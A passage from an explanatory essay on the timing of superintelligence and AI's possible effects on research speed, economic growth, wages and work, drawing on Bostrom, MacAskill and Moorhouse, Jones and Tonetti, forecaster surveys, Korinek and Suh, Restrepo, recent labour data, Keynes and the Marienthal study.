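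The economist Matt Clancy considers science as a whole in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Standard growth models suggest that societies put more weight on safety as they get richer, and Clancy takes this as a reason to weigh safety more heavily than faster growth, all else being equal. He also sees the case for acceleration, since people might accept a higher yearly risk in exchange for fewer risky years.

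In his own estimates, he weighs the benefits of science to health and income against forecasts of engineered pandemics. He finds strongly positive expected returns to science when he leaves aside the chance that such a pandemic ends civilization. Once he includes that chance, the result depends on how much one values the distant future and on whose forecasts one believes, because subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record at prediction) disagree widely about how likely it is.

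### Restricting technology at its source

People can also speed up some technologies and slow down others, instead of changing the pace of all of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of research in general. They also give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast research moves. In that case, humanity can survive if technology advances slowly enough, but past a certain speed the danger grows faster than the safeguards and catastrophe becomes certain.

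Toby Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports his argument that increasingly capable systems would make the danger visible, while sceptics assume it will stay abstract. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI. But as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they still seem to expect superintelligence eventually, and they suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition, so even their cautious route would alter human biology.

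### The deaths that delay allows

In the same paper, Bostrom asks when superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so going without superintelligence isn't safe either.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. Successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, well past the posthuman threshold. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. The limit is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year life expectancy,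 and it falls to 33 percent if success adds only 20 years to people's lives.

Bostrom then considers delaying launch while safety improves. If the initial risk is 20 percent and safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the best delay is a little over nine years, or about eleven if people also discount future years at 3 percent. With that discounting and no safety progress, they should never launch at a 50 percent risk.

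These delays are short because each year of waiting exposes each person to their own chance of dying, which Bostrom puts at 2.5 percent, or 25 times the state risk in the comparison above. If the transition risk is 20 percent and halves every 25 years, someone who wants humanity to survive should wait about 63 years, while his formula recommends launching immediately. At today's death rate, about 3.9 billion people would die during that wait.

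He would put most of any pause at the end of development, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once researchers have a system that is ready to deploy, they can test it and use it to speed up their own work, so a few months' pause then may improve safety more than years of pause beforehand.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion complained that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it as a general case for haste. In what appears to be his own reply, Bostrom said he would not defend the paper's standpoint as correct, but thought it could form part of a more plausible view.

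That is a large concession, since the calculation gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that for someone who counts them, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. But deaths would still occur during a delay, and few people would give them no weight.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It could drive research into secret programmes or towards less scrupulous developers, or let computing power accumulate so that progress is more explosive when it resumes. It might also never end, because each generation could find its own reasons to wait a little longer. A delay meant to make the transition safer would then leave people permanently in their present condition, with its yearly risk still adding up.

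## How fast research and economic growth could change material life

If artificial intelligence can do research, a shortage of people need not limit the supply of new ideas, because a company could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. Material life might then change over decades instead of centuries, though the speed would depend on what else holds back research and production.

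### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They imagine the century from 1925 happening ten times faster. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would come in late 1925, the first moon landing in mid-1929, and the first atomic test about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. People would not speed up to match, so it would be like living through an ordinary century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

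The argument starts from *AI research effort*, measured by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together these have the same effect as increasing training computing power more than tenfold a year. Such gains also reduce the computing needed to run a model of fixed ability by roughly the same factor. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, so companies could run about 25 times as many copies each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.

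The difference between AI and human growth rates matters little to research as a whole while AI does only a small part of it. At parity, when AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers, total research effort grows at close to the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one. Part of their evidence was that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. The research group METR later estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

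Their argument doesn't depend on present trends continuing after parity. In their conservative scenario, power shortages stop training runs from growing, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own development. Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power available to run models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario it grows 25-fold a year, because AI systems write better AI software, which makes them better researchers. They think there is a roughly even chance that such a *software feedback loop* would speed up progress.

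They calculate progress from research effort using the equation that Jones applied to a shrinking population, with research effort in place of the number of people. They set its exponent λ at ¾, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68 percent, because some of them duplicate each other's work. They set β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year in the long run. A century at that rate multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5, which is what "a century of progress" means in the calculation.

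To fit it into ten years, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that research effort would have to roughly double every year, a thousandfold increase over the decade. An ordinary century needs only a 50-fold increase in researchers, but those researchers work one after another instead of all at once. The conservative scenario far exceeds the requirement, and they calculate that it would bring more than three hundred years of progress. (Solving the equation for a smooth rise gives somewhat lower figures, about 80 years of progress if effort doubles every year and 280 if it grows fivefold.)

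They then raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to account for the physical side of research, such as laboratory equipment and drug trials that can't be rushed. The conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if AI development continues without a collective agreement to slow down.

### The assumptions behind the result

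With a margin that large, errors of a factor of ten or even a hundred in the growth of computing would not matter much. The result is more sensitive to three other assumptions.

- AI can substitute for people in nearly all the thinking that research requires. If people still had to choose the questions or judge the answers, research could go no faster than they could do so.
- The equation holds far outside the data behind it. The effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, and the conservative scenario extends the pattern to a ten-million-fold rise.
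- Extra thinking can make up for limited physical work. The tenfold allowance for experiments and equipment is a guess, and if some experiments are indispensable, no amount of thinking will replace them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think that physical work would not hold research back for long. AIs doing research could reanalyse old data, simulate some experiments, and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the rest. Investors would have strong incentives to pay for more laboratories, where people, and later robots, would do the manual work.

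They also point out that progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance fast enough to produce a century's worth of progress in total. That may be right about the average, but the average is little help in judging how ordinary life would change. If a decade produced a century's worth of progress in mathematics but no new medicines, people would live about as long as before.

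People would also have to turn the new knowledge into goods. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an *industrial explosion*, in which robots build factories that build more robots. So far, the need for human workers alongside machines has limited how fast industry could expand. Without that limit, output might double every few years or even every few months. Energy would not run out soon, since humanity uses only about 0.01 percent as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight.

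### Weak links

The main reason to expect slower change is that tasks depend on one another. A builder with unlimited bricks still needs somebody to install the wiring. A *weak link* is a task that is hard to automate and limits total output no matter how productive the other tasks become.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe output with the production function

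Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and αᵢ is that task's importance. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the tasks complement each other and every one of them is essential. If σ is 0.5, the function simplifies to

Y = 1 ÷ Σ (αᵢ ÷ Yᵢ)

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, infinite productivity in half of all tasks only doubles output. The arithmetic is the same as for a job with ten steps that take an hour each. If a machine does five of them instantly, the job takes five hours instead of ten, and the worker finishes twice as many jobs in the same time. If it does nine instantly, the job takes one hour and output rises tenfold. A hundredfold gain requires removing 99 percent of the work.

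For other elasticities, the gain is

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of total cost that goes to the automated tasks at the outset. The table gives new output as a multiple of old output.

| Share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of US output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
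| 33% (half of what the economy pays to labour) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity, σ, of 0.3 and treat cognitive work that people could do remotely as about a third of the economy. With these values, infinite productivity in all of that work would raise output by less than a fifth. The result depends heavily on σ, as the last column shows. If σ were 1 or more, infinite productivity in a single task would make total output infinite.

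Experience with computers is good evidence against an elasticity that high. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now gives each user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The same reasoning applies within research, where it greatly weakens the case for a century of progress in a decade. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 there too, AI makes thinking unlimited, and all the other work stays at today's level. If thinking is half of the work, effective research effort doubles, and by MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation a decade would bring about 14 years of progress. At 90 percent, it would bring about 33 years, and at 99 percent, about 78. A century of progress would require thinking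 to be about 99.6 percent of the work.

That is too pessimistic, because laboratories would not stay as they are. If they ran ten times as many experiments, the 90 percent case would rise from 33 years to 78. But the pace of research would then depend on how quickly people and robots could build and operate laboratories, and the growth of computing power is weak evidence of how fast they could do so.

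### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much automation has contributed to growth, using US data for private business since 1950 and for several industries since 1950 or 1987. Nobody has a record of which tasks machines took over each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for estimates, a step they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

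They find that on individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Automation therefore raises efficiency mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, the United States would have lost 87 percent of its subsequent growth in efficiency, even if the machines had improved just as fast. Much of this depends on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and workers in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

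Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more research. They run it once with machines improving at the past rate for private business as a whole, and once with all machines improving at the past rate for the computer industry.

With the general rate, growth accelerates for at least 50 years but is still only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. For about 75 years, growth is nearly the same whether or not machines will eventually be able to do every task. After that, growth explodes if they can. If they can never do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

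With the computer industry's rate, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. No real economy could have infinite income, so that date only marks where the equations stop applying. This version starts at 4.2 percent growth, about twice the general version's starting rate, so it is more useful as an extreme case than as a forecast. Jones and Tonetti label all their numbers preliminary.

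### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth* means economic growth far above anything in recent history. A common benchmark is 30 percent a year. Economists who take this possibility seriously mostly accept the weak-links argument, but they expect AI to remove weak links much faster than earlier machines did.

In today's economy, extra output can pay for more machines but not for more people, so workers become scarce relative to machines. If machines could do every task, extra output would in effect buy more workers, who would produce more output in turn. Suppose a fully automated economy invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and needs $2.50 of capital to produce $1 of output a year. Its capital grows by 3 percent a year. If technology doubles what each machine produces, capital grows by 11 percent a year, and another doubling raises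 that to 27 percent. In such an economy, better technology raises the growth rate itself, and faster growth pays for more research.

According to the literature review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a roughly 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth in efficiency over a decade.

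A fair objection to Jones and Tonetti's simulation is that history may be a poor guide to how fast the last weak links would disappear. Past automation mostly needed a new machine for each kind of task. An AI system that could learn any task, with a robot body for the physical ones, might take over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. Jones accepts that faster growth is "distinctly possible" and considers machines that can perform every human task. He and explosive-growth theorists disagree mostly about the last few percent of tasks. He argues that growth won't accelerate much until the vast majority of the weak links are gone, while they think that point could come fairly soon.

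Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, and playing professional sports. These may be different kinds of weak links. Better robots could eventually do the rewiring. Professional sports might stay human forever because spectators want to watch people, but a shortage of athletes doesn't stop anyone from building houses or making medicines. The production function treats every task as equally hard to replace, so it doesn't distinguish a task that blocks everything else from one that people simply value.

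Even if weak links hold down the total value of output, machines might make some goods, such as food, clothing and electricity, plentiful and almost free. Total output could still grow slowly, because people would spend most of their money on whatever remained scarce. Ordinary material life could then change more than one would expect from the growth figures.

Weak links may also make AI more dangerous. Jones notes that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do serious harm. Someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before the rest of the economy had gained much from the AI.

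### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. The experts who took part were a small and possibly unusual minority of the 4,866 contacted, though the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

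Participants forecast the US economy in general and then under three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- *Slow*: AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- *Moderate*: AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- *Rapid*: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

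The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely people use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent probability, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Half of them put the rapid scenario at 10 percent or less.

The table gives each group's median forecasts. Growth is the average yearly rate over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Participation is the share of adults working or looking for work at the start of 2030 and 2050.

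| | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Participation 2030 | Participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61% | 58.3% |
| Economists, rapid AI | 3.3% | 3.5% | about 59% | 55% |
| AI experts, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 61.1% | 60% |
| AI experts, rapid AI | 3.7% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 62% | 58.2% |
| Superforecasters, rapid AI | 3.7% | 4.0% | 59% | 54.6% |
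| Public, overall | 2.4% | 2.8% | 62% | 60% |
| Public, rapid AI | 3.5% | 4.5% | 60.6% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. Economists' median forecasts for 2050 are 59.2 percent if AI progress is slow and 55 percent if it is rapid, a difference of roughly 10 million people. Some decline is expected even with slow progress because the population is ageing. Some wages and jobs would be affected much more than others, but in both forecasts most adults are still working or looking for work.

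No group's median forecast comes close to explosive growth, even in the rapid scenario, where machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030. The growth rates forecast for that scenario have a precedent, since the US economy grew by about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. The reason economists most often gave for their caution was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips.

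The forecasts look less conservative when compared with the weak-links formula. Under rapid progress, economists expect output in 2050 to be about 25 percent higher than in their overall forecast. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in about 40 percent of the economy would produce that gain. With an elasticity of 0.5, 20 percent would be enough. That share seems low if machines surpass people at most tasks, unless adoption is very slow. The formula also leaves out any acceleration of research, which the rapid scenario explicitly describes.

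The uncertainty around the medians is also large. Under rapid progress, the economists' combined forecasts give about one chance in seven that participation falls below 45 percent by 2050.

Karger and colleagues broke down the spread in the economists' forecasts by source. For growth to 2030, about 79 percent of the spread came from each economist's uncertainty within a scenario. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress for only 0.3 percent. For participation in 2050, these two kinds of disagreement accounted for 40 percent and 0.2 percent. So these economists disagree far more about AI's economic effects than about how fast AI will progress.

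This fits the dispute over weak links, in which people can imagine the same machines and still expect very different growth. But the scenarios were broad, so two economists considering "rapid" progress may have imagined different machines, which would count in this analysis as disagreement about economics. Participants also saw historical growth rates, which may have moved their forecasts closer to those rates. The sample also seems to have included few people who expect extremely fast progress.

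### Ordinary material life in 2050 and 2100

Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in output over a lifetime. The table shows total output as a multiple of its 2026 level if each rate stayed constant.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (economists' low estimate for 2025–2029) | 70 years | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.5% (economists, overall) | 28 years | 1.8 | 6.2 |
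| 3.5% (economists, rapid AI) | 20 years | 2.3 | 13 |
| 5.3% (AI experts, rapid AI) | 13 years | 3.5 | 46 |
| 10% | 7 years | 10 | 1,200 |
| 30% | under 3 years | 540 | 270 million |

With growth of 2.5 percent a year, the country would be noticeably richer by 2050, but most of its material life would probably look familiar. People would have better medicine, more comfortable homes and more help from machines. By 2100 the change would be about as large as the one since the 1920s. Jones notes that US growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. The last century of that growth brought antibiotics, jet travel, national electricity grids and computers.

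Growth of 3.5 percent would cause that much change by the early 2080s, within the lifetime of many people now at school. If the gains were widely shared, by 2100 a typical person could afford what only the rich can buy today, except for things that are scarce by nature, like a house on a particular beach.

At 10 percent annual growth, output would increase tenfold before children born now turned 25. At 30 percent, it would increase more than 500-fold in that time. If energy use rose in step with output, after about 35 years an economy growing 30 percent a year would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so growth that fast would soon have to slow down or move into space. The 2100 figure in the last row is therefore not realistic, but even a decade at 30 percent would multiply output almost 14-fold.

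An ordinary household's income may not grow as fast as total output. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists' median forecasts were that the middle American household's income would rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $93,175 in 2050 after inflation, or to $100,000 if AI progresses rapidly. Those are gains of 16 and 24 percent over 27 years. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth by 2050 under rapid progress, up from 71 percent. If they are right, the middle household's purchasing power in 2050 will be close to today's, even though the economy will be about twice as large.

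All of these forecasts are for the United States, which is already rich. Most of the world's people live on much less, so just catching up with current American living standards would be an enormous change for them, and it would require no new inventions.

Steady growth is enough to refute the static view if it lasts for the rest of the century. The economists surveyed thought growth had only a one-in-ten chance of falling below 1 percent, and even 1 percent growth would double output by 2100. A defender of the static view can reply that growth will stop. The survey is some evidence against that, at least until 2050, but after that growth may well fade if the number of researchers stops rising and AI does not replace them.

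Steady growth less clearly refutes the looser belief that life will go on much as it does now. A society could become six times richer while its people still went to school, worked, retired in their sixties and died in their eighties. Those things would change only if some of the growth went into technologies that replace human work or alter how people age.

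## What would happen to work

Most adults live on wages and arrange their days around their jobs. Machines could end that even without a disaster. They might do so much work so cheaply that nobody could live on wages, or they might make people rich enough to choose to stop working.

### What sets pay when machines can do more

When a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it compete for the tasks that are left. Economists call this *displacement*, and it pushes wages down. But the machine also makes output more plentiful, which raises the value of whatever still needs a person. A bakery that buys a mixing machine bakes more bread, so it has more use for someone to sell the bread.

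New kinds of work have often replaced old ones. Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs mostly recombine elementary tasks that people could already do. For example, "prompt engineering", the job of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. If machines could do all the elementary tasks, they could do a new job as soon as someone invented it.

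Comparative advantage is a stronger reason to expect some work for people. A chef who washes dishes faster than anyone else in the kitchen still hires a dishwasher, because time at the sink is time she can't spend cooking. Similarly, people would have something useful to do as long as machine time was scarce, even if machines were better at everything. But this doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a computer can do an hour's bookkeeping for $2, no employer will pay a bookkeeper much more than $2 for it.

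### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Tasks combine as in the weak-links model, so each one is essential. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and general productivity is set to 1, then

output = 1 ÷ (Φ² ÷ K + (1 − Φ)² ÷ L)

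wage = (output × (1 − Φ) ÷ L)²

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is the amount of labour. The table applies these formulas to an economy with ten units of capital for each unit of labour.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
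| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Wages rise at first because people can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. Once machines can do more than about 70 percent of tasks, wages fall because too many workers crowd into the tasks that remain. At 91 percent, there are more workers than those tasks can use, so some go back to tasks that machines also do. The collapse in wages is then complete, and an hour of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns.

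More capital postpones it. With a hundred units of capital per unit of labour, the last row would begin at 99 percent. Wages therefore depend on whether people build up capital faster than machines learn new tasks.

Korinek and Suh simulate this race. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year, output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year, much as they have for the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. With their settings, wages end up at about 36 percent of their starting level, while output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but they begin to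 recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

That 18 percent growth requires people to invest 56 percent of everything they produce, which seems very high. If they invested 25 percent, capital would eventually grow by only 2.5 percent a year, and a much slower spread of automation would be enough to bring wages down.

Other assumptions also change the result. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when some tasks always remain for people. If machines also speed up research, wages can recover and keep rising, because better technology makes every hour of labour more productive.

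Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. A government that used such limits to make wages grow as fast as possible would start holding automation back around the fourteenth year of the 20-year scenario. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of the output it could have had.

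### Pay as the price of saved computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages would settle if AGI could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing without limit. He separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which does not. Energy, food and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and literature may be supplementary.

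In the model, machines eventually do every bottleneck task, either alone or alongside people. The number of people is fixed while computing power grows, so leaving any such task entirely to people would hold back everything else. This holds even though comparative advantage might seem to imply that people would specialise in some of these tasks. Some supplementary work may stay wholly human because replacing it isn't considered worth the computing power.

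A worker whose skill competes with machines then earns

wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to replicate the worker's hardest task

This wage stays above zero because the computing that the worker saves has other uses, but it doesn't grow with the economy. Workers in purely human jobs earn less than the cost of the computing needed to do their work, since otherwise employers would replace them.

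Labour's share of income can be no larger than people's share of the world's total computing power, counting both brains and machines. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹. On those figures, the world's 8.3 billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of its computers. If machines needed as much computation as brains do, AGI could not replace most workers until there were far more computers. But if computers' total power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match that of brains in roughly 12 to 17 years. Restrepo also cites a possible long-run total of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, at which labour's share of income would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

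But he proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and be better off.

I think this result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's, although the two appear to conflict. In Restrepo's model, workers need only each other's labour, so they can always go back to producing on their own. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are high before the collapse because people work with a great deal of capital, and workers lose that advantage when machines can use the capital without them. They keep what they could produce on their own, which is why the wage in the table ends at 1, where it began. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Total income from wages and land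 would still rise, but a worker who owned no land might be worse off.

The path to this outcome could be smooth or rough, depending on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, workers move gradually between tasks and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is the lack of a better algorithm, computers may take over a whole occupation as soon as somebody finds one, and wages in that occupation can drop suddenly.

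In either model, people could be poor in a very rich economy unless they owned part of it. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Whether governments would do so depends partly on how much political influence people keep once nobody needs their labour.

### What has happened so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use American payroll records to look for early effects of AI. They follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could do, and compare employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

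They find no widespread loss of jobs. Employment rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other groups, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

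Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, and several of their own checks weaken the case that AI is the cause. When they account for how many graduates work in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers falls from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else has hurt graduates, or that AI replaces the kind of knowledge colleges teach. The exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. They have since fallen behind by roughly 30 points, but about 13 of those points only undid that boom. In a large national survey, the gap that opened among young workers between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points and might have been zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

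Remote work could explain much of the same pattern. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studies 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When each is considered separately, much greater exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When Lambert and Schindler consider both together, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners remotely.

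Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat Lambert and Schindler's analysis with their own payroll data and found that exposure to AI still predicted a falling share of young hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and judge seniority partly by job title, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records and age.

The timing is another reason to be cautious about blaming AI. The economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released. EPI's *Class of 2026*, from a labour-market think tank, notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, although they are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic is another possible cause, and Conversable Economist's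 *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) observes that all of these explanations could be partly true. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, which fits AI better than a one-off shock, but remote work has also persisted, so it remains a possible cause.

AI may already be making it harder to start certain careers, but it has not displaced workers in general. The current job market is weak evidence about the long run. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are still rising when machines can do half of all tasks, so a healthy job market today is compatible with a later collapse in wages. It is also compatible with the economists' survey forecasts, in which most adults are still in the labour force in 2050.

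### Why rich people kept working

People might also give up work because they no longer needed the money. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted this in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*. He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher a century later, and thought three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would satisfy people's remaining urge to work.

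Keynes was about right on income, which grows about sevenfold in a century at the long-run American rate. But American employees in private firms still work about 34 hours a week on average, not the 15 he predicted. People took some of the extra leisure in other forms, such as longer schooling and retirement, but that accounts for only part of the difference.

The more people are paid, the more income they give up by taking an hour off. Many jobs are also only offered full-time. And people kept finding new things to want, including things whose value depends on what others have. Keynes had said that this last kind of want, the desire to be above one's neighbours, might be insatiable, but he still expected most people to have enough. A family that works longer hours to afford a house near a good school has to outbid other families doing the same, so everyone can get richer without anyone feeling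 able to work less.

Some people also like their jobs or the status their jobs give them. But several of these reasons for working depend on a decent wage. If an hour's work earned only enough to buy what a cheap machine could produce in that hour, a worker would lose very little income by taking the hour off. Keynes's failed forecast is therefore good evidence that growing rich does not by itself end work, but much weaker evidence that people would keep working if wages collapsed.

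Keynes also feared that people whose ancestors had always struggled for a living would not know what to do once they were free of that struggle, and might suffer something like a collective nervous breakdown.

### A village without work

In 1929 and 1930, the textile factory that supported most families in Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there with a team of researchers soon afterwards and published their findings in *Marienthal* (1933). They interviewed families, collected diaries of how people spent their time, and measured how fast people walked down the main street.

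The villagers now had unlimited free time but did less with it than before. Library loans fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging a fee. Men struggled to say what they had done between getting up and going to bed, and they walked slowly and stopped often. Most families had become resigned and lived without plans, and only about a quarter seemed unbroken.

Marienthal is a weak model of an age of plenty because its people were very poor as well as out of work. The families that coped best had nearly twice the income per head of those that had sunk into apathy. The villagers had also not chosen to be out of work, and they hoped it would end. A retired person with a good pension has no job either, and people do not generally assume that this has ruined her life.

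But poverty doesn't obviously explain why men with empty days stopped borrowing free books. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job provides a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, shared goals, a social position and regular activity. Other institutions could provide these, as schools, churches and clubs already do. But the villagers took less part in their clubs after the factory closed.

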